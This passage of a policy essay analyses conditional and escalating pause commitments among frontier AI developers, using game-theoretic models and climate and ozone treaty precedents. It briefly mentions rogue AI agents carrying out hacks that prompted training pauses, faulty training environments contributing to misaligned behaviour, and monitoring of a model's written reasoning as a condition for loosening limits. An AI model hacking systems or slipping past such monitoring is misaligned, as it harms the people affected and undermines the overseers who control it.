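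A single determined holdout makes this contract fail. With the 10 percent chance of refusal per developer used earlier, it fails about two times in three, and the sponsor pays about 1.1 per attempt on average. If everyone knows who the holdout is, the other nine can sign just to collect the payment. Lowering the threshold to eight would allow for a refusal, but signing would no longer be dominant. A developer that expected eight others to sign would get 8 by staying out and 5.5 by signing.

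Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas later ran experiments and found that such payments help crowdfunding projects succeed when they go to early contributors. For AI, the most plausible sponsor would be a government or a large foundation. The sponsor would have to be fairly confident that every company could be persuaded to join, and its offer would signal that confidence to the companies.

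### When it pays to ask for too much

In the binary conditional contribution mechanism, which the economists Reischmann and Oechssler described in 2018, each participant sets their own threshold by saying "I will contribute if at least *k* of us do". The mechanism then selects the largest group whose conditions are met. Participants can revise their numbers from round to round. In theory, if people keep switching to answers that serve them better and never risk a loss, they settle only on efficient outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the laboratory, groups using the mechanism contributed more than groups making ordinary voluntary contributions.

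In the ten-developer example, a developer can't lose if it commits to act only when at least four developers, itself included, do so, or if it sets a higher minimum. Suppose four developers set their minimum at four and the other six answer "never". The result is the stable coalition of four described earlier, in which members get 0.5 each and free riders get 4. A free rider can safely change its answer from "never" to "ten", because that answer binds it only if all ten act. Once all six have done so, every condition is met and all ten developers get 6.5. If one of the six goes back to "never", the other five drop out and it gets 4 instead of 6.5, so it has no reason to switch back.

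A developer that asks for ten participants overstates its true minimum, which is four, but it benefits because this takes away the others' chance to free ride. Only four of the ten developers need to do this. If four insist on ten and the other six ask for four, any developer that refuses leaves at most six acting and gets at most 6, less than the 6.5 it gets by taking part. If only three insist on ten, one of them can refuse, leave seven acting and get 7.

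The same tactic does harm when one of the ten will never join. If the other nine honestly ask for four, all nine act and the total is 58.5. If four developers insist on ten, only five or six act, and the total is 32.5 or 39. If all ten insist on ten, nobody acts. So a company should ask for more than it needs if its rivals are tempted to free ride, but not if one of them has already decided not to join. AI companies face both kinds of rival at once, and an outsider can't easily tell an inflated condition from a sincere one.

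### Matching what others do

Graded promises are less fragile than all-or-nothing ones. Suppose two companies each promise two weeks of safety testing plus half of whatever the other does. Both then test for four weeks, because 2 + 4/2 = 4. If the second company instead adds only a quarter of the first's testing time to its two weeks, the first tests for about 3.4 weeks and the second for 2.9. If the second does nothing, the first still tests for two weeks. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig showed that binding promises of this general kind, in which each party's contribution depends on the others', can make efficient outcomes stable even in games where each party would otherwise contribute nothing.

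A large party can also use a conditional promise to lead. Leif Helland, Jon Hovi and Håkon Sælen examined this kind of climate leadership in 2018. A conditional leader holds back some of its emissions cuts and makes them only if other countries cut too, whereas a country that leads by example cuts first and hopes others will follow.

The reserve has to be worth more to a follower than what the follower loses by joining. In the ten-developer example, joining sets a follower back by 2.5. One ordinary developer's restraint is worth only 1 to the follower, so an offer from a single leader isn't enough. If three leaders each make their restraint conditional on the follower joining, the follower gains 3, which is enough.

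### The European Union's offer of 30 percent

In March 2007, European Union leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 percent as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

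Neither word was defined by a number, and the choice of base year alone could change whether an offer met the condition. Around the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level. That looked larger than the EU's unconditional promise of 20 percent below the 1990 level, which was a cut of about 14 percent from 2005. Measured from 1990, however, the American offer was a cut of only about 4 percent. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent, which still allowed its total emissions to grow. In early 2009, the European Commission had suggested criteria for comparing countries, such as income per head and past emissions trends, but the leaders never turned them into a minimum standard.

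The EU also judged for itself whether its condition had been met, and its members disagreed about whether they wanted it to be. By 2010, the recession had made the cuts cheaper. The Commission lowered its estimate of the 20 percent target's annual cost in 2020 from €70 billion to €48 billion, and put the cost of the 30 percent target at €81 billion. The British, French and German environment ministers called for the higher target. Poland, which gets most of its electricity from coal, opposed it. A government that feared the cost could say that other countries had not done enough, and the Commission concluded that the conditions had not been met. The offer had no deadline, so it faded as 2020 approached without anyone having to give a final answer.

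Even with a clear trigger, the offer was probably too small to persuade countries such as China or the United States to rebuild their energy systems, because ten percent of the EU's 1990 emissions was only about 1 percent of annual world emissions. EU emissions in 2020 were more than 30 percent below the 1990 level anyway, helped by the pandemic. If other governments had suspected in 2009 that Europe could make that cut so easily, they would have had even less reason to make cuts of their own in return.

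Other countries made similar offers. Australia promised a cut of 5 percent unconditionally and up to 25 percent if the world reached an ambitious agreement, and Norway offered to raise its cut from 30 percent to 40. No country's conditions were fully met, so the higher targets lapsed and governments could be held only to their unconditional promises.

### What AI companies have offered

The heads of three frontier developers have made such offers. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so.

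In June, Anthropic's research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), *When AI Builds Itself* proposed that leading laboratories slow or pause together, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries acted under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped. It argued that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less.

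Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and could coordinate the pause with other laboratories, though it was unclear whether all of them would agree. When *Fortune* asked Altman why he did not meet Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to make a plan, he replied, "I think that will happen."

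Three further proposals came from outside the companies' leadership: a scheme for coordinated pausing from 2023, a conditional treaty from 2025, and a pledge for individual researchers from May 2026.

| Offer | Trigger | Named parties | Verification | Deadline for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Every other company and country pauses | None; everyone | None mentioned | None |
| Anthropic's institute | Leading laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions | None by name; in effect the US and China | Required, method left open | None |
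| Altman | Other leading laboratories agree | None firmly; the question concerned Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company | Unclear | None |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails tests for dangerous abilities | All frontier developers, if possible | Goodwill unless developers accept an auditor | None |
| Conditional treaty | Official safety institutes judge a risk unacceptable | States that join | Audits by those institutes | None |
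| Researchers' pledge | Enough researchers across the laboratories sign | Seven companies, as a first suggestion | Proof of employment, method unsolved | None |

On paper, the three companies' conditions are compatible, because a pause by every leading laboratory in the world would meet all of them. But Hassabis's condition fails if anyone refuses. If he withdrew, Anthropic would be without one of the world's best-resourced laboratories, and Altman without one of the companies in his proposed meeting. Neither has said how many laboratories would be enough, so it is unclear whether their offers would still stand. As with the EU's offer, each company would also judge for itself whether the others had done enough.

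Altman's offer leaves out more than the trigger. Oreskovic notes that nobody knew whether a pause would stop certain work completely or only slow it, or how the parties would be monitored. OpenAI has also proposed a broader arrangement, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes as an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects and slow them when necessary. The organisation would be responsible for collecting promises and announcing the result, provided that the companies and governments first agreed to create it.

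A shared measure of capability would also help, because companies could tie their promises to a number. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity for this purpose, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. It takes little compute to calculate and gives a single figure, which the word "comparable" did not. But companies would have to use the same hidden texts, and skill at predicting text is only an indirect sign of whether a model can hack into a bank.

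Amodei's September plan is better designed in one respect. It separates a step that Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from two steps that depended on them. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, much like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that within days Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow. Another company thus quickly agreed to match the one step that had no condition attached. This is only modest evidence that going first works better, since giving evaluators access is a much smaller burden than a delay, but it does suggest that companies should not make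 the less burdensome measures conditional.

The conditional steps have moved more slowly. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* that some technology leaders resent the idea that their companies can't ensure safety by themselves. A leader who feels this way is likely to answer "never" in the calculation above.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

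Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, tie restraint to a discovery. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
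3. The developer or an auditor notifies the other developers, which do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike an open-ended offer to pause, this scheme has a real trigger. A developer that had to stop alone after finding a danger would be tempted to test less carefully or hide the result. If its rivals also have to stop, testing carefully and reporting the result does less harm to its position in the race. However, a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test that also stops the leaders. An outside auditor who ran the tests for everyone would reduce both temptations. Alaga and Schuett consider this version, in which the auditor's contract with each developer would give it the right to warn the others.

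Alaga and Schuett leave much of the trigger undefined, including which result counts as a failure and how closely another company's model must resemble the failed one to be "similar". They call the threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, because a low threshold would stop the industry too often and a high one might miss a dangerous model. Compliance depends on goodwill unless developers agree to something stronger, such as a whistleblower programme or a legally binding contract. Developers also can't recall a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models. A visible pause by participants might not put enough public pressure on a developer that never joined to make it stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer of 2026, and no rival is known to have stopped because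 they did.

The treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 moves the decision to governments. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. Of the six offers, this one is clearest about who decides whether its condition has been met. But that condition is based on risk rather than on who has joined, so members would be exposed to a country that never joins unless they added a minimum-participation clause.

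### A pledge for researchers

A proposal from May 2026 relies on commitments from researchers instead of companies. Researchers at frontier developers would each promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the industry made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The first list of companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves the number of signatures and months blank because organisers would first survey researchers on which terms they would accept.

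A public website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the company. This would protect employees from retaliation and let everyone see how close the pledge is to taking effect. However, a careful researcher would want to know whether a company with almost no signatures is far behind in AI development or is the rival most likely to take the lead, and the website would not show this.

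The personal risks are also unequal. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses their job has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the pause may last longer than that. Researchers at Chinese companies could face trouble from their government as well as their employer. Because AI does a growing share of the research, a walkout may slow the companies less each year.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, is milder than the pledge. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Signatories include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Nobody who signed promised to do anything personally, so the number doesn't show how many would walk out. But over a thousand employees were willing to support the idea where their employers could see it, and the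 pledge would need to persuade only some of them to go further.

### What a complete offer would look like

None of the three companies' offers specified an event and a date that would trigger it. A company could fix this in a few lines. OpenAI, for example, might promise that from 1 March 2027 it would wait 60 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one, if Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published the same promise by 1 February. A named outside body would announce on 2 February whether they had.

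If Meta was likely to refuse, the offer could name a reduced measure for that case, such as a 30-day wait with the other three. This would prevent one refusal from ending everyone's restraint, as happened in the six-company example. Meta's rivals could still offer it the full wait in return for joining. OpenAI should not demand a Chinese signature for a measure this small. A 60-day wait fits within most estimates of the American lead, though only just within the shortest of them, and waiting before using a model delays the next one by at most that long. For a year-long pause, the condition would have to include China.

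Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for reversing the order. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead allows. The United States should therefore pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely can. Refusal would thus end the restraint rather than prevent it. An actual pause would also answer the suspicion that the offer is a trick. But the pause would use up the lead during the talks, and China could gain by dragging them out, so this plan would need a firm deadline even more than an ordinary offer does.

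### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks the companies' offers may be a cover for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. When the companies' leaders endorsed pacing on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season manipulation, as Berkowitz reports. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using talk of danger to win rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors, according to Fudan University. He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than on a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI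 to slow down*.

The charge identifies a real weakness, because a conditional offer requires nothing until somebody meets the condition. A company that expects Meta or China to refuse can offer almost anything and get credit for it. The timing of Anthropic's June proposal encouraged this suspicion. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the proposal, and it released a more capable model, Fable 5, five days after. Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" before he came to support pacing.

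OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they have already taken some steps alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, as OpenAI had. Both pauses came before Sacks's dare. Two days after the dare, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, adds that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly.

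These steps only partly answer the dare. The summer's pauses followed security incidents that both companies had good reason to fix anyway. The clearest unforced step came in November, when Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors. InfoQ notes that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous self-improvement took six more generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total at most 84 days.

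Still, the gap between 14 days and 60 doesn't prove bad faith. A sincere company in an assurance game would do a little alone and offer much more if its rivals joined, which is what Anthropic has done. Sacks also argued that weekend that slowing down lets America's adversaries catch up. If he is right, a company that passed his test by slowing a great deal on its own would be making a mistake.

The terms of a conditional commitment are a fairer test of a company's motives. A company that wants its condition to be met will name the rivals that must join, accept an outside judge and set a date, because vague terms make success less likely. A company that wants protection from competitors will care more about which rules those competitors must follow. It would have little interest, for instance, in a rule that applied only to the few largest developers and exempted small and open-source rivals.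 Anthropic and OpenAI could answer much of Sacks's charge by offering to slow down under such a rule.

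## Escalating commitments that start small and grow

An escalating commitment starts small and grows by set steps or at set triggers. A company that would never risk a year's delay on a rival's promise might still risk a week's delay. Usually each party takes the next step only if the others took the last one.

### One restraint of 30 or ten of 3

Suppose two developers are considering a restraint. Each loses 30 by carrying it out and gains 40 if the other does. If both carry it out, each gains a net 10. If only one does, it loses 30 and the other gains 40. A developer that has to carry out the whole restraint at once should agree only if it thinks the other is at least 75 percent likely to keep its word.

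The developers can instead split the restraint into ten steps, in each of which a developer gives up 3 and the other gains 4. Both take each step at the same time, and each stops as soon as the other misses one. A developer loses 3 if its partner cheats at the first step. If the partner cheats later, the developer loses less or even gains, because each completed step brings it a net 1. It should therefore agree if it thinks the other is more than 3/13, or about 23 percent, likely to be honest. It also learns about its partner from each step, since a missed step exposes a cheat while the stakes are still low.

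If both developers know that the tenth step is the last, each can save 3 by skipping it, because there is no eleventh step for the other to withhold. So neither takes it. Both expect this, which makes the ninth step effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first. By this reasoning, ten small steps achieve no more than one big one.

Small steps still make the problem easier to solve. A developer that cheats on the single large restraint gets 40 instead of 10, so only a penalty above 30 would deter it. Skipping the last small step gains it just 3, and a modest loss of reputation might outweigh that. It also helps if nobody knows which step will be last. A developer that cheats gains 3 now but loses 1 for each later step, so it does better to comply if it expects at least three more. That requires at least a 75 percent chance, after each step, that another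 will follow.

In an AI race, some steps will probably be more tempting to skip than others. The last one may be a promise not to build the model that would decide the race, and skipping it could be worth far more than 3. Steps also take time, and ten monthly steps would outlast an American lead of three to seven months.

### How far cooperation can get

The economist Joel Watson studied partners who don't know whether the other side wants to cooperate or to exploit them. In papers from 1999 and 2002, he showed that cooperation can begin however little they trust each other, as long as the stakes start low enough and rise slowly enough. If the first step in the example put 0.3 at stake and the total gain stayed at 10, a developer could reasonably start with a partner it thought only 3 percent likely to be honest. But the later steps would then have to be larger, and a patient cheat can behave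 well until they arrive.

Anat Admati and Motty Perry (1991) studied two partners who take turns paying towards a project that is useless until it is finished. Money already spent gives neither partner a reason to continue, and each would rather leave the remaining cost to the other. As a result, they may abandon a project worth more than it costs, or never start it. They do much better if they make pledges first and pay only once the pledges cover the full cost, as in the assurance contracts described earlier.

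Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews (2000) reached a more hopeful conclusion using a model in which people can contribute any amount in any period and see only the running total. If they are patient, want similar things and have enough periods, they can come close to completing the project, because each expects the others to stop if the total falls short. Finishing it requires an extra benefit that arrives only on completion. In the ten-step example, giving each developer a benefit above 3 once both had taken the tenth step would remove the temptation to skip it, and the earlier steps would then hold too. For a Chinese developer, that benefit might be permission to buy better chips.

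Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas (2002) studied cooperation in which no party can undo its earlier restraint. If one party cheats, the other can only refuse to go further, so the sole reward for taking a step today is the partner's next step.

Suppose each unit of permanent restraint lowers a developer's payoff by 1 a month and raises its rival's by 2, and both developers value next month's payoffs at 90 percent of this month's. A step of 10 units is then worthwhile only if the rival responds next month with a step of at least 10/(2 × 0.9), or about 5.6. The step after that must be at least 3.1. The steps can keep shrinking, but they can never end, because neither developer would take a step that it knew the rival would not answer. If every step after the first is the minimum size, they add up to 22.5 units.

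Cooperation usually levels off below the best outcome. Suppose the monthly cost of one more unit of restraint rises steadily, from 0 at the start to 2 at 20 units. The two developers would do best at 20 units, where an extra unit costs one developer as much as it is worth to the other. But the rival's matching unit comes a month later, so it is worth only 1.8 in today's terms, and restraint levels off at 18. If the developers valued next month half as much as this one, restraint would level off at 10. Lockwood and Thomas prove that when costs and benefits change smoothly like this, restraint stays below the best level however patient the parties are.

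Irreversible steps protect a coalition from sudden collapse, but they also make breaches harder to deter. After a breach, a developer bound by such steps can only refuse to add more restraints. Being able to drop all its restraints would be a stronger deterrent.

### Experiments with small steps

In 2007, John Duffy, Jack Ochs and Lise Vesterlund tested Marx and Matthews's theory. Students in groups of three each had six chips, which they could keep or put into a shared account. Each chip in the account paid everyone in the group, up to a total of twelve chips. Some groups decided once, while others could add chips over four rounds. In some versions, reaching twelve brought a bonus.

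Groups with four rounds contributed more, as the theory predicts. But they did so even without the bonus, which is essential to the theory, and even when the researchers hid what the other members had given. Players who couldn't see each other's contributions couldn't reward or punish them, so trust built on observed behaviour can't be the whole explanation. People may simply find it easier to give a little several times than a lot once. That would be less reassuring for AI commitments, because company boards are more likely to consider the total.

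Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng and co-authors found stronger support for gradual increases. In an experiment published in 2020, groups of four students in China played a weakest-link game. Everyone gained if all four contributed, but contributors lost their money if anyone refused. The researchers varied how the required contribution reached its full level of 14.

| Required contribution in the first six rounds | In the next six rounds | Groups that cooperated at the full level |
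|---|---|---|
| 14 every time | 14 | About one in six |
| 2 every time | 14 | About one in three |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | About three in five |

A sudden jump from 2 to 14 ended cooperation in many groups, so starting low wasn't enough. The students then joined new groups where the contribution was set at the full amount from the start. Those who had experienced the gradual increase were more willing to contribute at first, but their willingness faded when their new partners were less cooperative.

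This was an assurance game, so nobody could gain by letting the others contribute alone. The result suggests that gradual steps help companies that would cooperate if they trusted one another. It provides little evidence about a company that would rather free ride, and even with no incentive to free ride, about two in five of the gradual groups failed.

### Going first and inviting a reply

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to take the first step toward reducing tension with the Soviet Union without a treaty. It would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whether or not the Soviets promised anything, and invite them to respond with a step of their own choosing. Each step had to be visible from outside and small enough that the United States could still defend itself. If the Soviets reciprocated, the next step could be larger. If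 they took advantage, the United States would respond firmly but no more than necessary.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. How much the announcement contributed is hard to know, because the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had given both sides a strong reason to reduce tensions. A later attempt by Mikhail Gorbachev failed. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

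AI companies had a small exchange of this kind in late 2026. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal scores for how well its models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called this "responding in kind", although he thinks the measure has serious weaknesses. Publishing scores is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but unlike a delay, it can't be undone once rivals have seen them.

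Amodei relies on a similar process, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, which tends to make those companies more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is not worth it, since rivals copy the speed as well as the safety. Osgood's first steps avoid this problem, because the country that goes first gives something up and does not have to win anything to set an example.

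### Montreal's rising targets

The Montreal Protocol began with a fairly modest requirement, which its parties tightened twice in the next five years. In 1987, rich countries agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, to half the 1986 level by the late 1990s. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the phase-out forward to 1996, earlier than the original deadline for cutting use by half.

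New evidence prompted the increases. The protocol required scientific and technical assessments at least every four years. In March 1988, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and the same month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. The first cut probably also made later cuts cheaper by spurring the development of substitutes, as Dugoua's patent counts suggest.

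A single country cannot block a faster timetable for chemicals the protocol already covers. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on them, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a reluctant government knows it could lose a vote. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

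### The Paris Agreement's five-year pledges

The Paris Agreement is also meant to become stricter over time. Each country's new five-year pledge is supposed to go further than its last, and a collective review takes place two years before the pledges are due. But each country decides what counts as going further. Other countries cannot tighten its target by majority vote, and no one can reject a target for being too weak.

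Bård Harstad has modelled this arrangement, which he calls pledge-and-review. Each country proposes only its own contribution, and the others can do little except accept or reject the whole set of pledges. Each country therefore gives some weight to what the others want, but not much. In the earlier model with ten developers, giving partial weight to others' interests let a larger coalition form, so weak pledges can achieve more than a strict treaty that few countries join. But the pledges will not necessarily grow much stronger with each round, because each country still has the same limited reason to care about the others.

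The 2025 round was disappointing. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted their 2035 targets by the 10 February deadline. By the end of September, 64 parties, which together produced about 30 percent of world emissions, had submitted one. That November, the UN Environment Programme estimated that full delivery of all pledges would limit warming this century to between 2.3 and 2.5°C, down from its estimate of 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. A change in method explained 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C.

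The United States showed how easily a country can reverse an increased commitment. The Biden administration submitted a 2035 emissions target under the Paris Agreement in December 2024, and a month later President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the agreement. The other parties formally kept their pledges, so the withdrawal did not stop the cycle of pledges, but it gave them less reason to raise their targets.

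One advantage of a date over a trigger is that nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. But five years between reviews is far too long for AI. At the recent pace of progress, companies would need to review their commitments every few months.

### What moves the AI proposals forward

The main AI proposals of 2026 differ in what has to happen before the next step.

| Proposal | What leads to the next step | Whether a holdout can block it | Whether companies can reverse it |
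|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | The US government supports work on tools for slowing AI | No, though other countries can refuse to take part | It contains no restraint to reverse |
| Amodei's first step, September | Each company admits outside evaluators | No | Yes, by ending their access |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Companies in democracies agree, with government help; governments then seek a deal with China | Yes, a leading company at the second step and China at the third | Depends on the law or treaty |
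| Anthropic's speed limit, November | Anthropic lengthens its own wait, or lawmakers impose one | Not the voluntary wait; lawmakers can refuse to act | Yes, until it becomes law |
| OpenAI's evolving limits, November | Developers show that their safeguards are good enough | Yes, in practice, by overtaking those who wait | Yes, and the limits are meant to loosen |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatures, including Amodei's. It doesn't specify when anyone should use the tools it calls for or how much slower AI development should become. One signatory, Dean Ball, writes in a post quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still well above today's. Other signatories may want a much greater slowdown.

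Building verification tools is a good first step because a holdout can't stop it and it makes later steps easier. A government that can check a Chinese data centre has more to offer in negotiations.

### Amodei's steps and the speed limit

Amodei's three steps are ordered by how many parties have to agree. He writes that they need not happen strictly in that order, so talks with China could begin before American companies had settled their own limits. This keeps one refusal from blocking the other steps. But no step leads automatically to the next, and a company that has let evaluators in has promised nothing about its speed.

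In his November essay, Amodei proposes replacing much of the second step with legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the proposed law would block models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. A company could then no longer hold out by declining to sign. Lawmakers could block the step instead, and they may be no easier to persuade. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That suits a commitment meant to grow, because California, for example, could go further without waiting for Congress.

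The most original part of the plan is the speed limit, the wait before a developer may use a new model to improve the next one. During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, as Parekh notes, safety and security researchers can still use the model. A fixed wait slows development more as AI gets faster at improving itself:

| Days between model generations without a wait | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 60-day wait |
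|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87% | 60% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% |
| 10 | 42% | 14% |

These figures hold only if the whole wait adds to the time between generations. In practice, researchers can keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. The pattern is still useful because the rule has little effect while progress is gradual and a large effect if progress starts to accelerate sharply, without anyone having to agree that this has happened.

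The waits also add up across model generations. Four 60-day waits could lose 240 days, more than the lead rule allows for a six-month lead, while four 14-day waits lose only 56. So Anthropic can keep its present 14-day rule even if China never joins, but it could not safely keep a 60-day rule for more than about three generations.

No rule specifies when the 14-day wait should grow to 30 or 60 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports only that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that it will extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Parekh adds that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could drop the wait at any time, but its decision to move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work would take longer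 to undo, which makes it a more convincing signal.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's proposal differs in that the limit on capability would loosen over time while developers would have to provide more evidence. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appeared on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Developers would agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They would then move to the next level. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable.

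The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance, which is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This trigger is more meaningful than a date because it links the next step to the problem the pause is meant to solve.

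But the proposal is unfinished. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is harsher, calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text but not of the idea, because the limit would be quite strict if developers agreed on a number and a test.

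The proposal doesn't cover what happens when a holdout catches up. Suppose the signatories reach the limit with a six-month lead and stop. If the monitoring method they need takes a year to develop, the holdout reaches the limit after six months and passes them. They must then break their promise or accept second place. A limit tied to a safety discovery can outlast any lead the coalition has, so the agreement needs a rule for when a holdout gets close. It might, for instance, let signatories move up one small level at a time, and only with stricter monitoring.

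The leading company reaches any shared limit on capability first and has to wait while others catch up. This partly answers the objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A limit on capability would take away some of that advantage, whereas a limit on everyone's speed would preserve it.

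### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, as the measure for a limit. On the logarithmic scale it uses, a lower score is better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a much more recent model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but can't say what they will be. That range would be a natural place for a first limit.

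Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It misses what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes this his main objection, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures:

| OpenAI model | Score on pretraining | Anthropic's rating of overall ability |
|---|---|---|
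| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. It would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores.

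Kaplan raises two further problems. A company could stay under the limit while sacrificing almost nothing, by changing its training so that the score looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

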